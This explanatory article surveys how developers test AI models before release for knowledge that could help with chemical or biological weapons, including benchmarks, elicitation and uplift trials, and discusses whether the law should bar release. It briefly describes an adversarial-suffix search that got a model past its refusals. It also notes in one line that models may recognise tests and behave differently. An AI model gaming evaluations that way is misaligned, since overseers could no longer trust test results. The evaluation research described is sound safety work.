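# Testing AI models for dangerous information before release, and whether the law should ban releasing those that fail

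## What it means for a model to hold dangerous information

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, built by training it on an enormous body of writing, including websites, books, computer code and scientific papers. Some of that writing bears on how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The leading AI companies therefore test new models before release for dangerous information, meaning knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm. This testing is mostly voluntary. People disagree about whether the law should require it and whether a bad result should block a model's release.

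Part of the dispute comes from loose wording. The claim that a model "knows how to make a weapon" can mean several different things, and a rule that suits one meaning may be useless for another.

### How training leaves knowledge in the weights

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to make the correct word slightly more likely. The weights are billions of numbers, and no file inside the model lists its facts. But a model trained on enough sentences about a subject will complete new sentences about it correctly, which is enough to count as "knowing" the subject in this context.

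Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store this way. They generated biographies of imaginary people, so that no model could have learned the facts elsewhere, and trained models of many sizes on them. They then calculated the least information each model must contain to recall the details as accurately as it did. Models stored about two bits per parameter when trained on each fact about 1,000 times, and one bit when trained on each fact 100 times. At the higher rate, a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, holds 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The model can answer a direct question about a birthday that appeared only in the middle of a biography, so it does not store the facts as word-for-word copies.

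Models tend to need to be large to store obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested 201 models on roughly 1,300 harmless trivia questions of graded obscurity. Among models with published sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models of a given size recalled no more than older ones, although scores on reasoning tests rose steadily at fixed size over the same period. This suggests that models of a given size are getting better at using facts but not at storing rare ones. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, and its questions concern things like the founding years of universities, so it can't be used to estimate what models know about weapons.

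A model may not state everything it has stored. After the main training, developers add safety training, which rewards the model for declining certain requests or for giving only the harmless part of an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compared two variants of one model with the same architecture and the same original training text, in which the safety training was the only intended difference. What the variants would say about the material in that text depended on their safety training.

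Refusals can hide how much a model knows. On Bojie Li's trivia questions, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus models fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 61.9% for version 4.8. The later versions declined to answer far more often, and the paper attributes the drop more to those refusals than to lost knowledge.

A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer, which looks much like a safety refusal from outside. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 matched sets of questions. Each set had one question that no model could know the answer to, one that a model ought to decline for safety, and an ordinary version of each. They compared the internal activity of six small models as they processed the questions. The shift in activity from answering to refusing ran in much the same direction for both kinds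 of refusal (a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at its peak, where 1 would mean identical), and the differences emerged mainly in the later layers of the network. Someone with access to a model's internals might therefore learn to distinguish the two kinds of refusal, but someone who sees only the reply has little to go on and should not take a refusal as proof that the model lacks the information.

### From stored facts to actual harm

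People confuse four things: whether a model holds a fact, whether it can apply that fact, whether it gives a person real help, and whether it adds to the danger in the world.

A model can state the facts about a task and apply them to a problem, yet help a beginner no more than the internet would. Suppose a model can recite the frequencies of all 88 notes on a piano and explain why tuners leave certain intervals slightly impure. Suppose it can also work out, from a description of a sour chord, which string has slipped and which way to turn the pin. Now give two beginners a tuning lever each, one with the model and the other with an ordinary internet connection, and compare their pianos at the end of the day. The pianos may well be equally out of tune. The frequencies were already on the internet, and the hard part is turning the pin so that it stays where the tuner leaves it, which takes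 a feel in the wrist that comes with practice.

Researchers call that difference uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. It depends on what the comparison group already has (a search engine, a library, an older model) and on who the person is. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask sharper questions and can judge the replies. A specialist mostly gains speed and breadth. A state laboratory gains little relative to what it can already do, though a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms.

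There is no agreed threshold for how much uplift is too much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for lacking well-defined criteria and proposes some. One is that the task must concern a weapon meant to cause at least 100 casualties. That figure is a convention, but without one, two teams can disagree about whether the same result means the model failed.

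Tacit knowledge, such as the feel in the tuner's wrist, is know-how that people acquire by experience and find hard to put into words, unlike explicit knowledge, which they can write down. Laboratory biology requires a lot of it, which has long been the main reason to think a chatbot cannot turn an amateur into a weapon-maker. Chan and colleagues read the evidence so far as supporting a version of this view, in which uplift exists, but mainly in work done on a computer, and physical execution remains a substantial barrier.

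Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think the barrier is overrated. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Their transcripts show that the models could describe the work correctly, but not that a novice who followed the description would have succeeded, which is the point in dispute. The paper is therefore stronger evidence about application than about uplift.

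Still, the barrier may not be fixed. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a study in a harmless field, reports that models can infer unspoken rules from what experts do and explain them to novices. Machines can also do manual work, and Chan and colleagues describe tests in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly using a script written by an OpenAI model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found large gains for novices on computer-based tasks and argues that models may already be lowering the barrier of expertise. That inference goes well beyond the study's evidence, which included no laboratory work.

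Even real uplift creates risk only if somebody wants to do harm, can obtain the materials and equipment, has or can hire the remaining skill, and can get past any safeguards. Chan and colleagues distinguish lone actors, who gain information but usually fail at the laboratory work, from organised groups, which can pool skills, and from insiders, who already have laboratory access and whom safeguards on the model do least to stop. Biosecurity specialists often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people. The cult had intent and organisation, and the worry is that AI tools could provide what a similar group lacks.

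Nobody can measure this last step directly, because no evaluator can let a volunteer make a real weapon to see whether it works. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that "you can't test biology end to end". Every claim about risk is therefore inferred from results on earlier steps. In the same article, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists had not reached a consensus on how large the risk is.

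### Information hazards and dual use

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave the danger of true information its standard name. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A model that invents a plausible but useless recipe does not create one in this sense. One type of information hazard, the data hazard, comes from specifics, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a bomb. Another, the idea hazard, needs no such detail, because knowing that something is possible may be enough for a capable person to attempt it.

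Bostrom's third category is the attention hazard. He argues that an adversary must search through a huge number of possible ways of doing harm, and that anyone who points out the promising ones shortens the search, even if each is already public. Chatbots are good at shortening searches. Chan and colleagues describe a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour, although the exercise had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much time the chatbots saved. The most common reply to worries about AI is that everything a model says is already on the internet. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that models reveal new facts, but it doesn't address the claim that they shorten the search.

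Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary can infer from the effort to hide something that it is worth having. This seems to apply to testing too. A public notice that a particular model had failed a biology test would help regulators, but people seeking to cause harm could also use it to choose a model.

Dual use makes all this hard to legislate for, because the same knowledge serves protection and attack. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind pointed out in The Irish Times that whoever develops a vaccine or an antidote draws on the same information as whoever builds the weapon. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity, which helps vaccine designers and could in principle help someone with the opposite aim. In chemistry, a very small change can turn a beneficial tool into a harmful one. Chan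 and colleagues describe a drug-discovery program whose users changed its objective from avoiding toxicity to seeking it, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

International law deals with dual use by looking at purpose. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, judges activities by their intent and has no fixed list of pathogens or technologies, and says this has kept the treaty workable as biology changed. A test before release can't judge purpose because the model has no users yet. Developers therefore measure a model's capability and restrict it for everyone, or for everyone they have not vetted, which also hinders legitimate researchers. For example, Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considers safer in those fields.

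### Three ways to release a model

Most people use AI models as hosted services. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send in requests. The developer can watch for suspicious accounts, quickly tighten a filter or withdraw the model. It can therefore partly reverse a release if testing was mistaken, although it can't take back answers the model has already given.

Restricted release limits a model, or its most sensitive abilities, to approved users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run trusted-access programmes of this kind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that programmes for biology could build on the protocols drug companies already use to handle dangerous material. Each time a developer extends access to more users, it makes a new release decision, and it can draw on some experience of how earlier users behaved.

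An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer cannot recall the copies, monitor how people use them or stop someone from retraining the model to undo its refusals. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace. Removing dangerous knowledge from the weights before release would help if the removal lasted, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists durable removal among the unsolved problems. The test before release is therefore the last point at which the developer or a government can change the outcome for an open-weight model.

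Developers can choose a level of access between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* argues for tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Developers of specialist biological tools, as distinct from general chatbots, do not currently release them this way. In one assessment of 57 leading tools, cited by Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, and the assessors found no correlation between a tool's openness and how much it could help with misuse.

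### What a law would have to settle

The question of whether the law should ban dangerous models combines three decisions that a legislature could make separately. It could require developers to test their models but leave them free to release them whatever the results. It could also require models to pass, which means setting a threshold and deciding whether a model that crosses it can't be released at all or can be released with stronger safeguards. And it could give someone the authority to block a release, whether that is the developer under a legal duty, a regulator or a court.

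Whether a model passes depends on which of the four meanings of dangerous knowledge the test measures. A ban on models that merely hold hazardous facts would cover nearly any model with a good knowledge of biology, including many that are harmless. A ban on models that give material uplift is closer to the concern, but evidence of uplift comes from studies with human participants, which are slow and expensive. A standard based on actual risk would require a regulator to estimate the intentions and resources of unknown people.

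For now, developers mostly settle these matters themselves. In 2025, several large developers could not rule out, after testing, that a new model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with heightened safeguards, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI. No US federal law requires such a test, and Harvard's Belfer Center describes the safeguards on the most capable American models as mostly voluntary. The European Union and some US states impose partial duties, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's since 2 August 2026.

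## Testing what a model knows

The cheapest way to test a model for dangerous information is to give it an exam. An evaluator gives the model a few hundred questions on, say, virology, marks the answers, and compares the score with those of human experts or other models. An exam can show whether a model can recall certain facts and, if the questions are good, apply them. It can't measure uplift, because that requires a trial with human participants.

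To run an exam, the evaluator has to choose a threat, write questions or license them from a specialist group, find out how well experts answer them, get the model to answer as well as it can, mark the answers and decide what the score means. Developers do each step differently, and their choices can change a score by more than the gap between one model and the next.

### Writing the questions

A test question about how to make a weapon contains part of the recipe, and the answer key contains more. Test writers therefore have to ask about closely related information instead.

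The best-known public test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark, or fixed set of questions that anyone can use to compare models. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and consultants first drew up threat models, which are accounts of the steps an attacker would have to take. They then wrote 4,157 questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, each with four options. The questions cover what the paper calls the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, such as published research in an adjoining field or a single part of a process that needs many parts.

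At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The team dropped any question that specialists flagged as too sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitivity, and the team took legal advice on American export controls. The whole set cost a little over $200,000, a small sum for a company that trains large models.

The researchers tested whether questions about neighbouring knowledge are a good proxy for questions about dangerous knowledge, using 122 biology questions they had removed from the public set as too sensitive to publish. Two open models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones. When the researchers altered the models to remove the knowledge behind the public questions, the private scores fell too. This is decent evidence that the public set is a fair proxy, though it comes from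 two models from 2023, the larger with 34 billion parameters.

Researchers now use a slightly smaller version. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, lists about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on computer security and 408 on chemistry, compared with 1,520, 2,225 and 412 in the original paper. Scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore not be based on exactly the same questions.

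### Finding out how experts do

A model's score of 50% on a test is hard to interpret without knowing what a specialist would score. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity group SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, includes a specialist score for comparison. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover practical laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. The VCT comes closer than WMDP to testing tacit knowledge.

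The July 2026 version has 279 questions, but developers often use only the 107 that are text-only. Experts scored 21.1% on those, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 22.0% for an earlier set of 101 text-only questions.

These scores look surprisingly low for experts, partly because of the marking rule. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones, with no partial credit. Suppose an expert judges any one statement correctly 80% of the time. On a question with seven statements, the expert's chance of judging them all correctly is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. For someone who is right 90% of the time, it is about 48%. So a model can score more than twice as high as the experts while being only moderately better at judging each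 statement.

The experts did badly even though they could look things up. For multiple-response tests of this kind, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave experts 15 to 30 minutes for each question, none of which they had seen before. They could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The language models got a single prompt with no worked examples.

SecureBio has two companion tests, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (200 questions) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (100 questions, on pathogens that worry biosecurity experts). Experts answered only questions matched to their specialism, whereas a model has to answer every question. Meta lists the human scores as 33% and 31%. Reflection AI says, more exactly, that SecureBio reports these figures as above the median expert, so the median is somewhat lower.

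Models outscored the experts on the VCT some time ago. In Meta's comparison, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%. On the newer version, Reflection AI found that GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, the highest of 13 open models. An expert who scores 22% can still run a virology laboratory, though, so these scores show only that the models are better at answering questions.

### Getting the model to answer

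Evaluators want to know the most a model can do, since people who intend harm may work hard to reach that level. Drawing out a model's full abilities is called elicitation, and poor elicitation makes the model look safer than it is.

Refusals are the most obvious obstacle to testing what a model knows. Li and colleagues took one biology question and one on computer security, and reworded them until an open model, Yi-34B, refused to answer. They then ran an automated search for a string of characters that would make the model comply when added to the question. The search found one for each question in fewer than 50 steps, so the model had knowledge that it had refused to give. After the researchers removed the relevant knowledge from the model, 2,500 steps of the same search produced only gibberish. Two questions are too few to show how often a model that refuses a question knows the answer.

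The simplest remedy is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, either one that hasn't yet had safety training or one that the developer has trained to comply. Failing that, an evaluator can count the refusals and report the score with and without them. Reflection AI did this on one biology test, where its model Beam refused 4.9% of the questions. Excluding refusals raised Beam's score from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth among 13 models. On the VCT and its two companion tests, Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers and did not report them separately.

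*LLM Novice Uplift* also scored refusals as zero on a long-form virology test. This is appropriate for measuring how much help an ordinary user would get, but it can understate what the model knows. For an open-weight model, what it knows is more important, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove the refusals.

Evaluators should use a separate test for whether a model refuses dangerous requests. SecureBio's BioTIER has 398 high-risk requests that a model should decline and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Beam declined 64.6% of the high-risk requests, the second-highest rate of the 13 models, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. A response counts as an answer even if it is wrong, so these rates don't measure how much Beam knows.

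The wording of the instructions also makes some difference. Meta tried six sets of instructions on its Code World Model before choosing which results to report. VCT scores ranged from 20.2% to 24.0%, and scores on the human pathogen test from 28.9% to 34.0%. A long prompt telling the model to act as a panel of three world-renowned experts did worse than no instructions on all four tests Meta used. Such effects are hard to predict, which is a reason to try several prompts and report the best result.

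Tools can affect a model's score far more than prompts do. LitQA, part of a public set of biology tests called LAB-Bench, asks about findings that usually appear in only one scientific paper. When Meta gave its four models a search tool and a library containing the papers, their scores rose sharply. A model that can look things up doesn't need to have memorised them, so a low score on a test without tools is less reassuring if the model has internet access.

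An attacker can also try more than once. Reflection AI ran a computer-based test of whether models could get DNA orders past suppliers' checks. The model Beam averaged 27.9% across all its attempts, but 51.6% when the evaluators counted only the best of three attempts at each task. A novice who can't tell good attempts from bad ones would get the average score, while someone who can recognise a good answer would get closer to the higher one.

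Formatting errors can also make a model appear to know less than it does. Reflection AI's test software told models to give their answer in a format that included a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software recorded no answer. Reflection AI noticed and corrected for this, as Meta did when two of its models gave badly formatted replies.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

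### Marking, and correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing will still get about 25% on a test with four options per question. To estimate how much it really knows, suppose that it knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, getting a quarter of those right. Then

score = *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*), which gives *k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75.

A score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60%. A score of 25% becomes zero, and a score of 100% stays the same. The table applies the correction to published WMDP scores, with the original result for OpenAI's GPT-4 in the first row.

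| Model | Tested by | Biology | Biology, corrected | Chemistry | Chemistry, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Li and colleagues | 81.6% | 75% | 59.7% | 46% |
| Code World Model | Meta | 78.1% | 71% | 64.6% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Meta | 83.2% | 78% | 65.9% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Meta | 86.3% | 82% | 73.3% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 86.4% | 82% | 76.5% | 69% |
| Beam | Reflection AI | not given | | 62.4% | 50% |
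| GLM-5.3 | Reflection AI | not given | | 78.2% | 71% |

The correction widens the differences between models by a third, so the 18.5-point gap in chemistry between GPT-4 and GLM-5.3 becomes about 25 points. It is only a rough guide, because it assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that ruled out two wrong options on every question and guessed between the other two would score 50%. Its corrected score would imply that it knew a third of the answers, although it knew none for certain.

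Multiple-response questions need hardly any correction for guessing. Someone guessing whether each of four statements is correct has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right, and with ten statements the chance is 1 in 1,024. But scores in this format can't be compared with four-option scores. Meta wrote one of its private tests in both formats, and the Code World Model scored 69.5% on the questions with a single right answer and 28.7% on those with several. The questions differed too, so the format may not explain the whole gap, but a score of 29% or 70% "on biological weapons knowledge" would mean almost nothing to a reader who didn't know the format.

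Chance can also affect scores on small tests a lot. Meta calculated a margin of error of about six points either way for the Code World Model's score of 23.8% on the VCT, so the model could plausibly be a little worse than the experts or clearly better. On the 107 questions of the newer version, the 4.4-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Beam is about five questions. Running the test several times, as both companies did, averages out the variation in a model's replies but can't make up for having few questions.

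According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to combine its facts into a workable sequence of steps. They suggest using a high score as a reason for closer examination, for example by biosecurity experts who try to get harmful help out of the model.

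A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it was tested badly. Refusals, poor prompts, missing tools and formatting errors all lower scores. Allowing the release of models that score low seems sensible, and it would suit a legal requirement because the test is cheap and automatic, but a regulator would need to know how hard the developer had tried to get a high score.

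### Protocols, long answers and private tests

BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can notice that a procedure won't work, which is harder than choosing the right fact from four options. It uses ordinary laboratory protocols covering 11 techniques. Each protocol contains a mistake that would make the experiment fail, along with harmless changes, and the model has to find the mistake without being given options. The four models in Meta's report scored between 12.5% and 25.0%, compared with between 78% and 86% on WMDP's biology questions.

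ProtocolQA, another part of LAB-Bench, is a similar test with multiple-choice answers. The model is given a protocol with a faulty or missing step, along with a bad result, and chooses the change that would fix the problem. All four models did worse than human experts on its 82 questions. The Code World Model got about half of them right, compared with 17.7% on BioLP-Bench. Some of that difference must come from having options to choose from.

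Long-form tests also give no answer options, and they don't specify what an answer should include. World-Class Biology, from SecureBio, has 96 questions about 46 research scenarios. Biologists with doctorates score below 14% on average. Beam scored 37.9%, and the best open model in the comparison, Kimi K3, scored 47.9%.

Having experts mark thousands of these answers would be slow and expensive. Reflection AI used a jury of three language models, which marked the answers against an expert-written list of required points and relevant errors. All three were also among the 13 models being compared, one of them in a compressed version, so each voted on its own answers. A majority vote limits the effect of any bias this causes, but an outside body might reasonably insist on markers that are not among the models being tested.

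Developers and specialist groups keep some of their tests private because unpublished questions can't easily end up in a model's training data and can test knowledge closer to what is actually dangerous. Meta built two private tests with an outside partner, Frontier Design Group. For the first, specialists listed the laboratory work involved in acquiring, producing and processing dangerous agents, then substituted organisms with similar properties that could do less harm. They wrote 300 questions about the substitutes, covering practical know-how and failed experiments. For the second, they wrote 60 full protocols for 15 such organisms and drew 400 questions from them, such as which step was missing.

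This is closer than WMDP to the work an attacker would have to do, and it doesn't create a manual, though outsiders can't check the questions. Meta reports that its Code World Model scored 43.6% on the protocol questions, but readers can't judge how hard the questions were, whether the answer key was right, or what a virologist would have scored.

### The Code World Model report

Meta's report shows how a pre-release assessment combines these elements. The Code World Model is a fairly small model (32 billion parameters) built to write and understand computer code. Meta planned to publish its weights and wanted to know whether the model would add to the risk from three open-weight models already released in 2025: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b.

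The biological tests covered knowledge and experimental design, meaning the ability to plan experiments, adapt them and find their faults. Meta divides knowledge into formal and tacit, though a written question can test only whether a model can put tacit knowledge into words. For each ability, Meta started with public tests and moved on to private ones. The most sensitive group of tests, which Meta calls high-risk, consisted of its own two tests and SecureBio's human pathogen test.

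On SecureBio's three tests, the coding model did about as well as human experts: 23.8% against 22.0% in virology, 31.2% against 31.0% on human pathogens, and 32.7% against 33.0% in molecular biology. The other three models did better on all three tests, and Meta concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to increase the risk meaningfully.

Meta concludes that the model performed at or below the level of the others throughout. This slightly understates the model's performance on BioLP-Bench, where it scored 17.7%, against 15.9% for Llama 4 Maverick and 12.5% for Qwen3-Coder. The gap to Qwen3-Coder is larger than the margins of error. The model still scored seven points below gpt-oss-120b, so Meta's conclusion holds if the comparison is with the best model already available.

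Meta acknowledges several gaps in its testing. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models, so it did not test what the model could do after being retrained to be more harmful. It also left out tasks involving images or very long documents. Refusals were not much of a problem, since the Code World Model refused none of the biology or chemistry questions, although gpt-oss-120b refused between 3% and 4% of the questions on one of Meta's private tests.

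### The Beam report

Beam, the first model whose weights Reflection AI has published, has 501 billion parameters, many more than the Code World Model. It came eighth of 13 open models in molecular biology, with 48.5%, tied for third on the VCT, with 52%, and came first on the human pathogen test, with 61%. That last score is about double the expert reference, but four other models scored within a percentage point of it. Reflection AI concluded that Beam adds nothing material to what other open models already offer in biology. It based this conclusion on these results, computer-based tasks, a small trial with human participants and an outside evaluation.

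The evidence on chemistry is thinner. Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, among models whose scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection AI cautions in its report that the score reflects knowledge on a forced-choice test, and that even a high score wouldn't by itself demonstrate an ability to make or use chemical weapons. Of the 412 chemistry questions in WMDP's original version, 130 concerned general knowledge of the materials and only 78 concerned how to make them.

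Reflection AI's test procedure probably lowered Beam's score. It followed the original procedure, in which the model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the software checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates as most likely to come next. Beam is designed to reason at length before answering, which this procedure prevents. Meta let its models write up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments), so the two companies' chemistry scores in the table above are not strictly comparable. GPT-4's original score is a better comparison for Beam's, and the two are less than three points apart.

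Reflection AI describes 62.4% as showing limited capability. But that score corresponds to knowing about half the answers, under a procedure that doesn't let the model reason before answering, so it isn't the low score that Li and colleagues would find reassuring. The support for the company's conclusion comes from comparing the model with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which know more chemistry by this measure and were already available. The chemical-weapons part of the company's report gives no scores from any other test, though it also relies on an outside evaluation.

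Meta's report has the same gap. Its private tests all concern biology, and the only chemistry test it lists is WMDP. Both companies therefore judged their models' knowledge of chemical weapons largely from the same 408 public questions. Neither tested for knowledge of radiological or nuclear weapons, although policymakers usually treat them as part of the same problem.

### Leaked questions and tests that are too easy

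WMDP's questions and answers have been on the internet since 2024, and developers train new models on text from the internet. A model that has memorised the answers will look more knowledgeable than it is. Private questions, like the 122 that Li and colleagues held back, can help detect this. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably seen the answers. Meta's report doesn't include this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the rise in WMDP scores since GPT-4 comes from models having seen the answers.

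Public questions can also make a score too low. Li and colleagues designed WMDP partly to test methods for removing knowledge from models. Their method cut one small model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, which is close to guessing, while the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points. The method also removed most of what the model knew about introductory virology. If the law set a pass mark on a public test, developers would have a strong reason to remove whatever that test covers, and a regulator would find it hard to tell whether they had removed anything else. SecureBio makes both problems less likely by issuing new, dated versions of its private tests.

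Even a test that nobody has leaked or trained for stops being useful once most models do well on it. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on WMDP's biology questions in 2024, and the best model in Meta's report scored only five points higher. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish a strong model from a very strong one, especially if a few of the questions have faulty answers. For biology, Reflection AI used harder tests instead of WMDP.

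Comparisons with experts are becoming less useful in the same way. All 13 models in Reflection AI's report beat the expert reference of 31% on the human pathogen test, and the weakest scored 48.3%. A law that set its threshold at expert performance on this test would now cover all 13 models, which anyone can already download, although that threshold might have seemed natural a few years ago.

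## Measuring whether a model's help makes a difference

Because an exam can't measure uplift, researchers also run trials with volunteers, much as they would for a drug. They give some of the volunteers access to a model, then compare how well those with and without access do at the same task.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign the volunteers to groups at random. If volunteers could choose, the more capable ones might mostly pick the model, and they would have done better even without it. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, apart from their access to the model.

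The control group can use the ordinary internet, since anyone planning an attack would already have it. Keeping AI out of that group is now difficult because search engines show AI-written answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The researchers blocked AI tools on the volunteers' laptops and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally.

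Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they need a safe substitute. In some trials, volunteers write plans or answer questions, and in others they do laboratory work that requires similar skills but uses harmless materials. The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had five written tasks, each on a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into instructions for one weapon.

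The people who score the work shouldn't know who had the model, or their expectations may affect the scores. In Hong and colleagues' trial, two couriers collected the volunteers' samples and mixed those from both groups before other staff tested them. The volunteers inevitably know which group they are in.

Researchers also have to decide how much to help volunteers use the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that volunteers often use the model less than researchers expect. Some don't realise, for example, that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment. Most of the specialists interviewed for the paper thought that a trial meant to find the most a model can do should use people with some training in using AI. Such a trial may also need a version of the model without safeguards. A trial with untrained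 people and the public version measures what an ordinary user would gain, which may be much less.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word assumes an improvement that the evidence may not show. The concern is fair, since in two of the best-known trials the group with the model did slightly worse on the main measure.

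### Trials of written work

One of those two was an early trial by the think tank RAND, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three people played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored each plan on a nine-point scale.

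Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and those written without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time if chatbots made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when this figure is below 5%.

Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added two teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15. A third added team, skilled at getting around a chatbot's refusals, came first with 5.24. Its members earned their biology score mostly by carefully reading academic papers. Their plan also did not go through the formal review, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

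Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of the time couldn't help with planning a biological attack. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The trial had only four control teams, so one weak team could change the average a lot. One of the two chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the trial partly measured its safeguards. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers shouldn't treat RAND's trial, or another from the same period, as conclusive.

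OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use the model. Experts scored the answers out of ten for accuracy, and access to GPT-4 raised the average by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. The two gains aren't quite comparable, because only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

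Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it had run. Researchers make this correction because each additional comparison raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, because no correction would have been needed.

Later trials found larger effects. Anthropic ran a planning trial in 2025 with 8 to 10 people in each group, according to a survey of earlier trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The uplift ratio was 2.53 for people using Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for those using Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 would mean no difference from the control group. With so few people, one or two very good or very bad plans could change these ratios considerably. In an earlier trial with 30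 experts, Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems and found that access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is about three and a half times as accurate. The paper gives the figure as 4.16 times, which appears to be a ratio of odds. The one exception was a test with long written answers on virology, where the model group scored 0.534 and the control group 0.582, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

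### The laboratory trial

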